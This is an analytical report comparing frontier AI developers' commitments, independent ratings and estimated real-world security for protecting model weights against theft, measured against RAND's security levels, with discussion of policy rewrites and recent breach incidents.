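1. A model that greatly speeds up AI research would be among the most valuable things a state could steal, so it would attract OC5 operations. SL4 is not designed to stop those.
2. A thief could use the model to speed up its own research, which would erase most of the developer's lead.
3. A developer needs a lead to be careful. Without one, it can't stop to study a dangerous model without being overtaken.
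4. SL5 takes years to build, so a developer can't wait until it needs it.

Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a foreign rival and wants to spend six of them checking a new research model before it builds a successor. If the weights stay secure, it finishes the checks with a three-month lead. If the rival steals the model on the first day of the checks and needs a month to get it running, the lead shrinks to one month. The developer then has to cut the checks short or fall about five months behind.

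The first premise looks strong, since few things seem more likely to be a state's top priority than AI that can build better AI.

The second is less certain. AI research needs a lot of computing power, so a thief with few advanced chips would gain less. Google DeepMind also points out that weights are worth less without the systems around them. A state might also steal research know-how instead, and then even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't preserve the lead.

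The third premise is that the developer would use its lead to work on safety. If it would race ahead anyway, SL5 would still keep the model away from a hostile state, but it wouldn't make development much more cautious.

Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to this view than its current policy does, because it allowed for a standard above ASL-4. The current recommendation starts earlier, when the pace of progress doubles, but Anthropic sets no higher threshold. It would recommend roughly SL4 whether a model made progress two or ten times as fast, unless it recalibrated to a stronger attacker.

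### Can a company do this alone?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, defended the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his personal views. He argues that a company can't achieve protection against states by itself in the time available and that trying would do more harm than good, but he doesn't claim that weaker security would be enough.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the ASL-4 thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to secure the weights against state-backed programmes by then were to pause development, "potentially for years", or to restrict the models so severely that the effect would be the same. He cites RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not possible at the time.

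That judgement supports Karnofsky on SL5 but doesn't settle the question for SL4, which RAND never called impossible. His argument largely treats the two levels together as "state-backed programs". If ASL-4 meant SL4, as GovAI reads it, RAND's remark about SL5 is not a good enough reason to drop it, although the two-year deadline might be.

Karnofsky also thinks that pausing alone would achieve little, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity. For that reason, he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back.

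Karnofsky also does not expect a pause to persuade governments, because of what he calls the "grey zone", in which a developer may be unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused on such evidence would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

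Karnofsky argues that the ASL-4 promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company had declared that a model had crossed the threshold, its policy would have called for a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the threshold, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His admission is more credible because it is unflattering to his employer, but it also supports a change he had spent about a year pushing for.

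Karnofsky also questions whether protecting model weights should be the top priority. He worries that the effort to reach ASL-3 took attention away from less glamorous work that would protect against many kinds of attack. This concern fits with Anthropic's decision in May to put general hardening ahead of the isolated-network project.

Karnofsky admits that when he was promoting policies like Anthropic's old one, he already thought that keeping states away from the weights was unachievable if powerful AI came very soon. He supported the goal anyway, as a shared aim that companies could start working towards. Anthropic called its safeguards achievable in its 2025 text, and a reader who took ASL-4 as a firm plan for SL4 or SL5 would have relied on it more than Karnofsky did.

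A developer could agree that it can't reach SL5 alone and still think the world needs it. The practical disagreement is then about preparation, which costs much less than running the whole company at SL5. If the work takes years, a developer that waits for an international agreement before starting won't be able to comply when the agreement arrives. Anthropic's mock research environment is a very small-scale example of this preparation.

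### What did the rewrite weaken?

GovAI concluded that Anthropic had weakened its commitments on future security but kept its existing protections. Anthropic also dropped the lower of its two old research thresholds, which applied to a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job.

Researchers at GovAI disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place. They became more positive after studying it, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old exception had made every commitment conditional in principle. They preferred that the company say openly what it would do rather than make a promise it was unlikely to keep.

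That seems right about honesty, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little in place of ASL-4. GovAI suggests the company could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. There is a precedent in the 2025 policy, where Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic could have committed to a similar figure for research towards SL4 without a pause, and outsiders could have tracked it.

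Another commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), found nothing in the table of thresholds and safeguards that seemed likely to bind Anthropic in any important way, and judged that the Risk Reports, the roadmap and the internal approvals mattered more. GovAI also values the reports and the roadmap, but notes that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

GovAI worries too that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency.

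### One number, several meanings

The main difficulty for a crosswalk is that "SL4" can now describe either a company's own obligation or its advice to everyone. The table shows three entries that an analyst might reasonably label SL4, all for models that automate or greatly speed up AI research.

| Policy | Status of the state-level protection | What the company owes if a close rival ignores it |
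|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Requirement, with an exception | ASL-4, or a public acknowledgement that it has lowered its safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Recommendation to the industry | Its own research and monitoring plans, with no set security level |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Recommendation to the field | Security that it judges adequate |

A crosswalk that recorded only the number would show no change at Anthropic between 2025 and 2026, even though the company had withdrawn the commitment. It would also put Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same level. If it recorded only what each company promises to do whatever its rivals do, Anthropic would have ASL-3 for its weapons thresholds, which is about SL3 with a caveat about insiders, and Google DeepMind would have no fixed level.

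The two companies' recommendations also apply to different models. If a model doubled the pace of AI progress but still needed human researchers, Anthropic would recommend roughly SL4, while Google DeepMind would probably recommend SL3 because it reserves SL4 for full automation.

Summaries easily omit these conditions, which can lead an analyst to record a promise that the developer didn't make. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that models able to automate Google's AI research teams "face the framework's highest Security Level 4 protections". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a careful commentary by a member of GovAI's team, opens by saying that the company "commits to" a higher security standard for misuse. In both cases Google DeepMind had made a recommendation, and it can meet its own test in other ways.

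## How do independent safety ratings score security?

A safety rating is a score or grade that an outside organisation gives a developer against published criteria. Four ratings touch on the protection of model weights, and they disagree widely about which developers do it well. OpenAI, for example, scores 5 percent on one security measure, 67 percent on another and zero on a third. Ratings are therefore harder to compare than they look, even though scores lack the conditions and footnotes found in policies.

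No score in any of the four converts into a RAND level, because none of them measures which attackers a company could stop.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the same twelve policies that METR compiled. It comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Its 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

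A policy gets between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion. A bare mention earns 10 percent, partial coverage 25 and moderate detail 50. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scored the security criteria first, and two others then checked every score for consistency. The quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores are public, so readers can check them.

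Two groups of criteria deal specifically with preventing theft of weights, which Stelling and colleagues call containment. The first covers thresholds, meaning how much protection a model must have once it reaches a given capability. The second covers the protective measures, including whether the company shows they are enough.

Together these count for very little. The study has four dimensions of equal weight, and containment is a small part of two of them:

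- **Measures:** 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.35, or about 4.4 percent of the total
- **Thresholds:** 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.35, or about 1.7 percent

A company that went from zero to full marks on the two criteria devoted to security would gain only about six points overall. A few other criteria, such as those on monitoring, cover security along with other safeguards. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33, against a median of 18. Readers can learn almost nothing from these totals about how either company protects its weights.

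Half of the threshold score is for describing the required protection in words, and half is for putting it in numbers. G42 got the highest score for words, 90 percent, partly because it promises to make theft "highly unlikely" even by state-sponsored groups. G42 makes that promise for its level 2, but the controls it lists for that level look more like SL2. The mismatch did not lower G42's score, because Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is well designed. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

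Anthropic scored 50 percent for its written policy, and Stelling and colleagues comment that it doesn't define a containment threshold for ASL-4. That is debatable, because the policy they scored did say ASL-4 would protect weights from state-level adversaries. This is about as specific as G42's promise, but Anthropic lacked a plan for achieving it.

Google DeepMind has the highest combined threshold score, 63 percent, because it cites RAND's levels and links them to capabilities. Stelling and colleagues count the RAND levels as partly quantitative, which is generous because RAND doesn't estimate the probability of stopping an attack. OpenAI scores 5 percent because it doesn't state what would count as sufficient containment.

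Amazon scored highest on security measures, with 74 percent. Its policy has nearly three pages on security and includes specific encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49 percent, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 each, Meta 10, and xAI and Naver zero.

Amazon's score reflects the precision of its policy, which is useful to a reader, but a policy can be precise about fairly basic measures. RAND's benchmark places encryption below SL3, so a company could describe its encryption in full detail and still be far from SL3. Amazon's policy also doesn't specify an attacker to defend against.

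Anthropic lost marks because its policy details the controls for ASL-2 but gives only broad outcomes for ASL-3. It had described many of its ASL-3 controls in a separate report in May 2025, but Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so that report didn't count towards the score. They argue that a framework is a lasting commitment, while other documents may only record what a company did once, and that counting everything would favour large companies that publish a lot. Those reasons are sensible, but leaving out the report means that Anthropic's 40 percent understates what it has published about security.

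### What would count as proof?

One criterion, which makes up 40 percent of the score for measures, covers proof that the containment measures are sufficient. Amazon again got the highest score, 50 percent, because some of its controls are checked with formal methods, mathematical techniques for verifying that software behaves as its specification requires. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 25 percent for testing their security, and the other eight companies got 10 percent or less.

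Even Amazon's evidence falls some way short of the proof a RAND level would need. A formal check can show that an access-control program never lets in someone without permission, but not that a criminal gang would fail to steal the credentials of someone who has it. A company also has to decide which attackers its measures should stop before it can prove them sufficient, and Amazon leads on this criterion without having made that decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that none of the twelve companies proves its containment sufficient.

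If a company's score for verification by an outside party is higher than its combined score for definition and proof, the higher score counts. A developer could therefore, in principle, keep its defences secret and still get full marks by letting a qualified auditor examine them. But only Anthropic and OpenAI describe a substantial outside check, and each got 25 percent for it. Anthropic had planned independent audits without making them mandatory, and OpenAI required independent security audits for High models but gave no details for Critical ones.

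### Google DeepMind's objection and Anthropic's fall

SaferAI also published ratings in July 2025, and Anthropic's score fell. SaferAI attributed the drop partly to a change two months earlier that excluded more insiders from the threats ASL-3 is meant to protect against.

A rating of commitments can reasonably penalise a narrower commitment, but SaferAI's method has also changed. Its first ratings, in October 2024, counted everything a company had published, including research papers and the documents that accompany new models. Stelling and colleagues count only the framework. A company with good papers and a thin policy could therefore lose marks between editions without changing anything, so a fall in its score since 2024 doesn't measure how much security it gave up.

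Google DeepMind publicly objected that the July 2025 ratings didn't take all of its safety efforts into account. The objection is correct, and the current method excludes some of those efforts by design. This matters for security in particular because Google DeepMind writes that its own protections may often exceed the levels it recommends, and a rating based on the recommendations can't reflect the difference.

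Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with strong internal practices might score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They answer that the criteria cover things a company should disclose anyway, and that unpublished work doesn't help if the framework is meant to hold the company accountable. This argument works well for naming an attacker but less well for the details of controls, which a company has good reason to keep secret. Google DeepMind could meet the criticism without publishing those details by having an outside auditor confirm that its measures reach the level it recommends.

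Changes in Google DeepMind's score can also be misleading. Stelling and colleagues list five ways in which version 3.0 of its framework was weaker than version 2.0, such as vaguer capability thresholds and less information about who makes decisions. None of the five concerns the recommended security levels, but someone who saw only that the score had dropped might assume that Google DeepMind had weakened the protection of its weights.

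The scores are also getting old. Stelling and colleagues revised the study in 2026, but they still score Anthropic's May 2025 policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy. Anthropic has since withdrawn its ASL-4 commitment, which would probably lower its threshold score, and Google DeepMind has introduced level 2+, which might raise its own.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators cover far more than written policy and draw on public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven reviewers, mostly academics, grade each company from A to F in each domain, and the institute averages their grades.

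Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six domains. OpenAI came second and led the other domain, risk assessment. Google DeepMind came third. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades.

This index scores security as part of an indicator called "Risk Treatment", which also covers other ways of reducing risk. If every indicator counted equally and security made up a third of this one, security would account for less than 1 percent of the index.

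It is impossible to know how much security affects a company's grade, because each reviewer decides how much each piece of evidence counts and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. One reviewer might mark a company down sharply for excluding insider threats from its security standard, while another might not consider the security of model weights at all. Readers couldn't tell from the average of their grades which reviewer had considered it.

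The institute's advice to companies suggests that security didn't count for much in their grades. It publishes recommendations for all nine, on subjects such as whistleblowers, military work, audits and pledges to pause development. None of them is to protect model weights better. The reviewers may still have been dissatisfied with the companies' security, but the omission makes a good grade very weak evidence of good security.

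The published reasons for Meta's rise from sixth to fourth, for example, don't show that its security improved. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a framework that has more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats, and with rewards for people who report dangerous flaws. Meta still promised to protect the weights of its most dangerous models only as far as was "commercially practicable".

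Anthropic's grade has the opposite problem. Reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", which may well have lowered its grade, but a developer can take on a controversial military contract and still protect its weights from theft.

Four of the nine companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral) are known mainly for models whose weights anyone can download. RAND's scale doesn't apply to published weights, so even a perfect security indicator would need a separate rule for these companies.

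Some of the index's broader findings describe weaknesses that also appear in companies' security commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. The index's evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's September announcement that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold.

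### What earned points in the White House study?

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased and proprietary model weights. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024 to show they were keeping the commitments.

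They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each scored yes or no. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed about 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. They used only material that the companies had released themselves. Three indicators cover weight security:

1. The company describes security controls that specifically protect model weights. General good practice in cloud security doesn't count.
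2. It has a programme for detecting insider threats to its models or AI services.
3. It restricts access to the weights to staff who need it for their jobs. Restrictions on code or data don't count.

These make up a tenth of the overall score, a larger share than SaferAI gives security. The next table shows the companies with at least one point, except Palantir, whose published scores conflict.

| Company | Controls for weights | Insider-threat programme | Access limited to staff who need it | Score |
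|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |

Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17 percent for weight security in their summary, with eleven companies at zero, but 23 percent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company. The five companies in the table have eight of 48 possible points, or 17 percent. In the detailed score tables, Palantir has all three points, which raises the total to 11, or 23 percent, and leaves ten companies at zero.

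The lower figure is probably intended. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the companies with zero, and write that no company received full marks and that only Anthropic indicated it had an insider programme. These statements would all be wrong if Palantir had three points. Whichever figure is correct, weight security had the least public evidence of any commitment.

Some points were surprisingly easy to earn. Anthropic earned the first point for writing that it was putting in place controls such as two-person approval, and the second for mentioning an insider-risk programme under ASL-2 in its policy. It missed the third because the policy discussed tools for managing access but didn't state that they restricted access to the weights. Slightly different wording might have earned it full marks with no change in its security.

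A developer can earn the insider point by having a programme for detecting insiders, even if it doesn't promise to stop them. A few months after the cut-off date, Anthropic excluded insiders with access from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. It could have kept its point because it still had a programme.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence. They acknowledge that a company may have kept its commitment without publishing anything, and that too much openness about security could weaken it. But at least one company earned each of the three points, so they argue that others could disclose more without much harm. I think that's right for statements as general as "only staff who need the weights can reach them", which gives a thief almost nothing to work with.

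The zeros given to eleven of the sixteen companies are less alarming than they sound, because some have little to do with secrecy. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, which for Meta was Llama 3.3, and Meta had published that model's weights. They also point out that the commitment makes little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models.

Several companies published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with these accounts. Salesforce, for instance, cited its program for rewarding people who report security flaws, but it got no point because it didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems. On security, Wang and colleagues criticized broad assurances about "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards" that came with no supporting evidence.

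The results are almost two years old. OpenAI's May 2026 document describes staff screening and training, and monitoring for unusual activity, which would probably earn OpenAI the insider point today and raise its score to 100 percent. However, the document may only describe controls OpenAI already had.

### AI Lab Watch and extreme security

AI Lab Watch, where Zach Stein-Perlman published his translation of company policies into RAND levels, also has a scorecard with a category called "prep for extreme security", which covers how ready companies are for SL5. The scorecard's site, last updated in September 2025, gives Google DeepMind 5 percent, Anthropic 3 percent and the other five companies zero.

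This is the only one of the four ratings aimed at a particular part of RAND's scale, and readers can look up its score separately from the total. A score of 3 percent does not mean that a company has almost no security. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. A company could meet the whole SL3 benchmark and keep out most criminal gangs, yet reasonably score close to zero because it had done almost nothing about isolated networks or the other measures that SL5 requires.

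The two-point gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic doesn't mean much, because both are near the bottom of the scale. Most of the scale's range is for work nobody has done.

The scorecard's last update came before Anthropic's 2026 work on isolated research environments, which is fairly literal preparation for SL5. Anthropic's score might be higher now, but it has also dropped its commitment to ASL-4, and a scorer would have to decide how to weigh the two.

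### Why do the ratings disagree?

The table compares the security scores. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which doesn't score security separately. "No score" means the rating doesn't cover the company.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: containment thresholds | Stelling and colleagues: proof that containment suffices | Wang and colleagues: weight security | AI Lab Watch: extreme security |
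|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30% | 25% | 67% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 5% | 25% | 67% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 63% | 25% | 33% (as Google) | 5% |
| Meta | 38% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 67% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 50% | 33% | No score |
| xAI | 13% | 10% or less | No score | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 13% | 10% or less | 0% | No score |
| Cohere | 13% | 10% or less | 0% | No score |
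| G42 | 45% | 10% or less | No score | No score |
| Magic | 25% | 10% or less | No score | No score |
| Naver | 5% | 10% or less | No score | No score |

OpenAI shares first place for disclosure and last place for thresholds, and both results are fair. Wang and colleagues gave it two points for disclosure because, by the end of 2024, it had published an article about how it secured its research systems, including a protected environment and access controls. Stelling and colleagues scored it badly on thresholds because its policy doesn't state how much protection is enough.

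Google DeepMind does almost the reverse, publishing goals in RAND's own terms but less about what it does to reach them. The threshold score is more relevant to what a company is aiming for, while the White House score, though out of date, is a better guide to what the company has disclosed about its controls.

A zero means something different in each rating. Stelling and colleagues give a zero when the policy doesn't mention the subject, and Wang and colleagues give one when they find too little public evidence for a point. A zero from AI Lab Watch means no credit for SL5 preparation. Meta's two zeros in the table are therefore findings about different things and don't reinforce each other much.

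The overall rankings differ for similar reasons, and security accounts for very little of the difference. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, whereas the other ratings also give credit for work such as safety research.

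### Could an analyst convert a score into an SL number?

If an analyst divided each percentage scale into five equal bands and matched them to SL1 through SL5, OpenAI would be at SL1 for its thresholds and SL4 for its White House score. Amazon would be at SL2 for the thresholds and SL4 for the containment measures in the same policy. All seven companies on AI Lab Watch's scorecard would be at SL1, including any that had actually reached SL3.

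Choosing better bands wouldn't fix this, because the scores, unlike RAND's levels, are averages, in which a strength makes up for a weakness. A company with well-described controls for its weights and strict limits on staff access, but no insider-threat programme, would get 67 percent from Wang and colleagues. But it couldn't meet RAND's SL3 benchmark, however good its other two controls were, because SL3 requires an insider-threat programme.

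Full marks on the three White House indicators wouldn't establish a company's RAND security level either. The indicators don't measure quality, so a company could earn all three points with a minimal insider threat programme. It could also earn them without using encryption, which none of the indicators covers.

The threshold score comes closest to being useful to an analyst, because it concerns how much protection a company says it needs. But it rewards clarity, even when the goal is low. A policy for SL1 could score very well with Stelling and colleagues if it promised to stop amateurs with a budget of $1,000, gave a percentage for how often it would succeed, and applied this to every dangerous model.

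## What do the comparisons show about actual security?

Almost all of these comparisons grade documents, and a document protects model weights only if four conditions hold:

1. The text commits the company to something.
2. The company carries it out.
3. The resulting controls work.
4. They work against the attacker the company named.

The promise leads to real protection only if every condition in this chain holds, so their probabilities multiply. If an outsider accepts that the text is binding and gives each of the other three conditions an 80 percent chance, provided the ones before it hold, the overall chance of real protection is only about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). For some companies, 80 percent would be too generous an estimate, and the overall chance would be lower.

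### From a policy to a working control

Anthropic's security is the easiest to follow because the company now publishes regular Risk Reports on its models and safeguards. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic explained that its older policies had defined ASL-3 partly by listing required controls, an approach it had come to find "overly rigid". ASL-3 is now mostly a set of goals, which makes a breach harder to prove because a missing control is no longer conclusive. But the report lists the attackers that ASL-3 excludes, which the current policy doesn't, so an analyst can still classify ASL-3 by attacker without going back to the 2025 text.

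Whether a company carries out its policy is harder to see, even from inside. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it warned that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, describes an error that lasted from that month until April 2026. The outside firms that Anthropic pays to rate its models' answers were using models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, across about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse.

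Those filters guard against misuse, not theft. But Anthropic had announced that ASL-3 was active, and the company took eleven months to notice an exception covering 50,000 people. A server outside the approval system, or a forgotten copy of the weights, could go unnoticed in the same way.

Anthropic's February report describes ten security controls, some in useful detail. Employees' computers run only approved software. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Requests from outside approved networks fail even with valid credentials. The August report also lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and, according to ai.rud.is, did not identify which six. The February list had one visible redaction, in the entry on approval by a second employee.

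The extra redactions make the list less useful for a comparison with RAND's benchmark, because any control on it is now more likely than not to have a limitation that the public can't see. They don't show that the controls got worse, since Anthropic may have described the controls' weaknesses more fully in the unredacted version.

The best evidence that controls stop the named attacker would be a realistic test, in which a team with an OC3 attacker's money and months of time tried to steal the weights and the company published roughly how far it got. In 2024 Anthropic planned to have outside teams simulate sophisticated attacks, including by insiders. The February 2026 appendix on weight security contains no results from such tests. In it, Anthropic does admit that stopping the attackers ASL-3 excludes would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

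### What have developers said they achieved?

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Security then became part of their case for releasing those models, because someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. Stein-Perlman, who collected the four companies' claims in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, thought SL3 was appropriate for such models, since criminals who stole the weights might publish them.

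| Developer | What it said it had achieved | Level the claim suggests | Stein-Perlman's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High protection against most attackers, including organised cybercrime and corporate espionage teams | Near SL3, with a gap for insiders | Adequate if true, but the exclusion of insiders with access is dubious |
| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | None | Nothing substantive; his guess is slightly above SL2 |
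| Google DeepMind | The SL2 security that its framework recommended | SL2 | Credible, but too low for these models |
| xAI | Enough security to stop "a motivated non-state actor" | Up to SL3 | Very implausible |

OpenAI's claim is the hardest to judge. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI believed it was meeting its High standard, but OpenAI didn't say so explicitly. It also didn't name any attacker whose success would prove the claim wrong.

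His verdicts on Google DeepMind and xAI rest more on reputation than on evidence. Neither company justified its claim. He believed Google DeepMind, presumably because SL2 is a modest level for a company with Google's experience. He disbelieved xAI because few technology companies are that secure and "even Google doesn't claim to be". He added that on the day xAI made the claim, a news report revealed that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of conversations with its chatbot. That incident involved users' data, so it is only weak evidence about the security of xAI's model weights.

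The same scepticism ought to apply to Anthropic's claim, which is about as ambitious as xAI's. The main difference is that Anthropic has described its controls, so readers can check more than its reputation.

A year later, Anthropic was making much the same claim, although its models had changed considerably. In its August 2026 report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, Anthropic still excluded state attackers with novel methods and insiders with access, and said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could currently stop them. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions, even though it had an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest available model. He thinks the theft of the unreleased model would be extremely bad.

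Anthropic gave reasons to expect protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. Its safeguards also make stealing the weights more attractive, because stricter customer checks and better protection against distillation make it harder to get a model's capabilities by using it as a customer.

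Google DeepMind's earlier claim covers SL2, but since April 2026 the company has recommended SL2+ for models that could help with weapons, so the claim doesn't show whether the company meets its current recommendation. OpenAI's May 2026 list of controls improves on the phrase "sufficiently minimized", though OpenAI still doesn't specify how capable an attacker the controls should stop. xAI made its claim before its June 2026 framework took effect.

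### Estimates of current security levels

A handful of people have estimated where leading developers stand on RAND's scale, and most of their estimates fall between SL2 and SL3. The basis for these estimates varies a lot.

The earliest of these estimates is from February 2024. In a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave an "informed guess" that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. He had worked on Anthropic's security when the team was two part-time people, but he left in 2022, and the team had grown to a few dozen by the time of the talk. RAND had published only a ten-page interim report by then, so he can't have checked companies against the full published benchmark. He had, however, spoken to RAND's authors and credited them with influencing the talk.

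Lisa Thiergart, the first author of the 2026 SL5 standard, gave her own, slightly higher estimate in *Security*, after RAND had published its full report. She thought most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with a few of the most advanced perhaps starting on some of SL4.

A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies "broadly" at SL3 without explaining the basis for that rating. It does point to some published controls that go further, such as Anthropic's rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices, which appears in RAND's SL4 benchmark. But a few SL4 controls don't bring a company closer to stopping an SL4 attacker if it has gaps at lower levels. RAND warned that companies must comprehensively implement a broad set of practices to avoid significant gaps.

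The Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 probably comes closest to inside knowledge, because it relies on two people familiar with the matter. They are anonymous, though, so readers can't tell whether they compared the companies with RAND's benchmark or gave an overall impression.

Even employees may have incomplete information about their company's security. In the dispute over *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, one Anthropic employee wrote that their impression was that the company met its standard, but that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

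The estimates rise a little between 2024 and 2026, which might mean that security improved or that different people were guessing. The five estimates roughly agree, but they aren't independent measurements, because the field is small and its members read the same reports and talk to each other.

The conclusion with by far the strongest support is that none of these companies is securely at SL4. None of the estimates puts a developer there, and Anthropic says it can't stop the attackers SL4 is meant to stop, a weakness it has little reason to invent. It is much less certain whether a given developer has reached SL3.

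### What do break-ins and leaks show?

In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, reported that they had broken into OpenAI. The team of three used Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026) and said they needed less than 72 hours (CBS News, *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they reached an internal code repository and then told OpenAI about the flaws. They received a $6,500 reward, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les chercheurs de Hacktron AI ont utilisé Claude pour pirater OpenAI*.

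This suggests that any estimate near SL3 is too high. Three people working for three days is nine person-days, less than the several weeks that RAND's OC2 attacker, a single professional, has. An SL3 company should be able to stop ten experienced professionals working for months.

But the researchers reached code, not weights. In its 2026 report on know-how, RAND says that a company can centralise and secure its weights, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. The break-in is therefore more direct evidence about OpenAI's insight security level than about its weight security level. It shows that some of OpenAI's outer defences failed against a small effort, but not what would have happened if the team had gone on to look for the weights.

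The researchers' use of Claude also raises a problem for the scale itself. RAND defines its attackers by staff, time and money, and hasn't changed the figures since 2024. Meanwhile AI has made each hour of an attacker's work more productive. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a fall in the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it, from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If an OC2 budget now buys what used to be an OC3 operation, a company that met SL3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since may in effect have slipped to SL2. (Defenders have AI too, so the net effect is uncertain.)

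Anthropic's incidents are of a different kind. In April 2026, it learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to models they weren't supposed to use. They could access one of these, Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found out from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. Anthropic says nobody took any weights.

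The contractors could use the model but not copy it, so Anthropic could cut them off. The incident therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about protecting weights. The outside tip is more worrying, because it means Anthropic's own monitoring hadn't caught the misuse in the weeks before.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026 a configuration error revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and that later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. No attacker was involved in either incident, so they don't correspond to any of RAND's attacker classes. The essay treats Anthropic's recent lapses as proof of "a low baseline security posture", yet it also places frontier companies at roughly SL3. Both can be true only if Anthropic protects its weights much better than its websites, suppliers and code. That's plausible,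 since the weights are worth more, but the essay gives no evidence that it does.

### Why neither a breach nor silence settles a level

None of the incidents above involved stolen weights. Even a confirmed theft wouldn't establish a company's level unless outsiders knew a good deal about the thief. RAND's levels describe what a system can probably stop, so an SL3 company should expect that a determined intelligence agency could steal its weights, and a gang may occasionally succeed too. A theft by one professional with $10,000 would count heavily against SL3, but a theft by a state that had spent a year and $10 million would hardly count at all.

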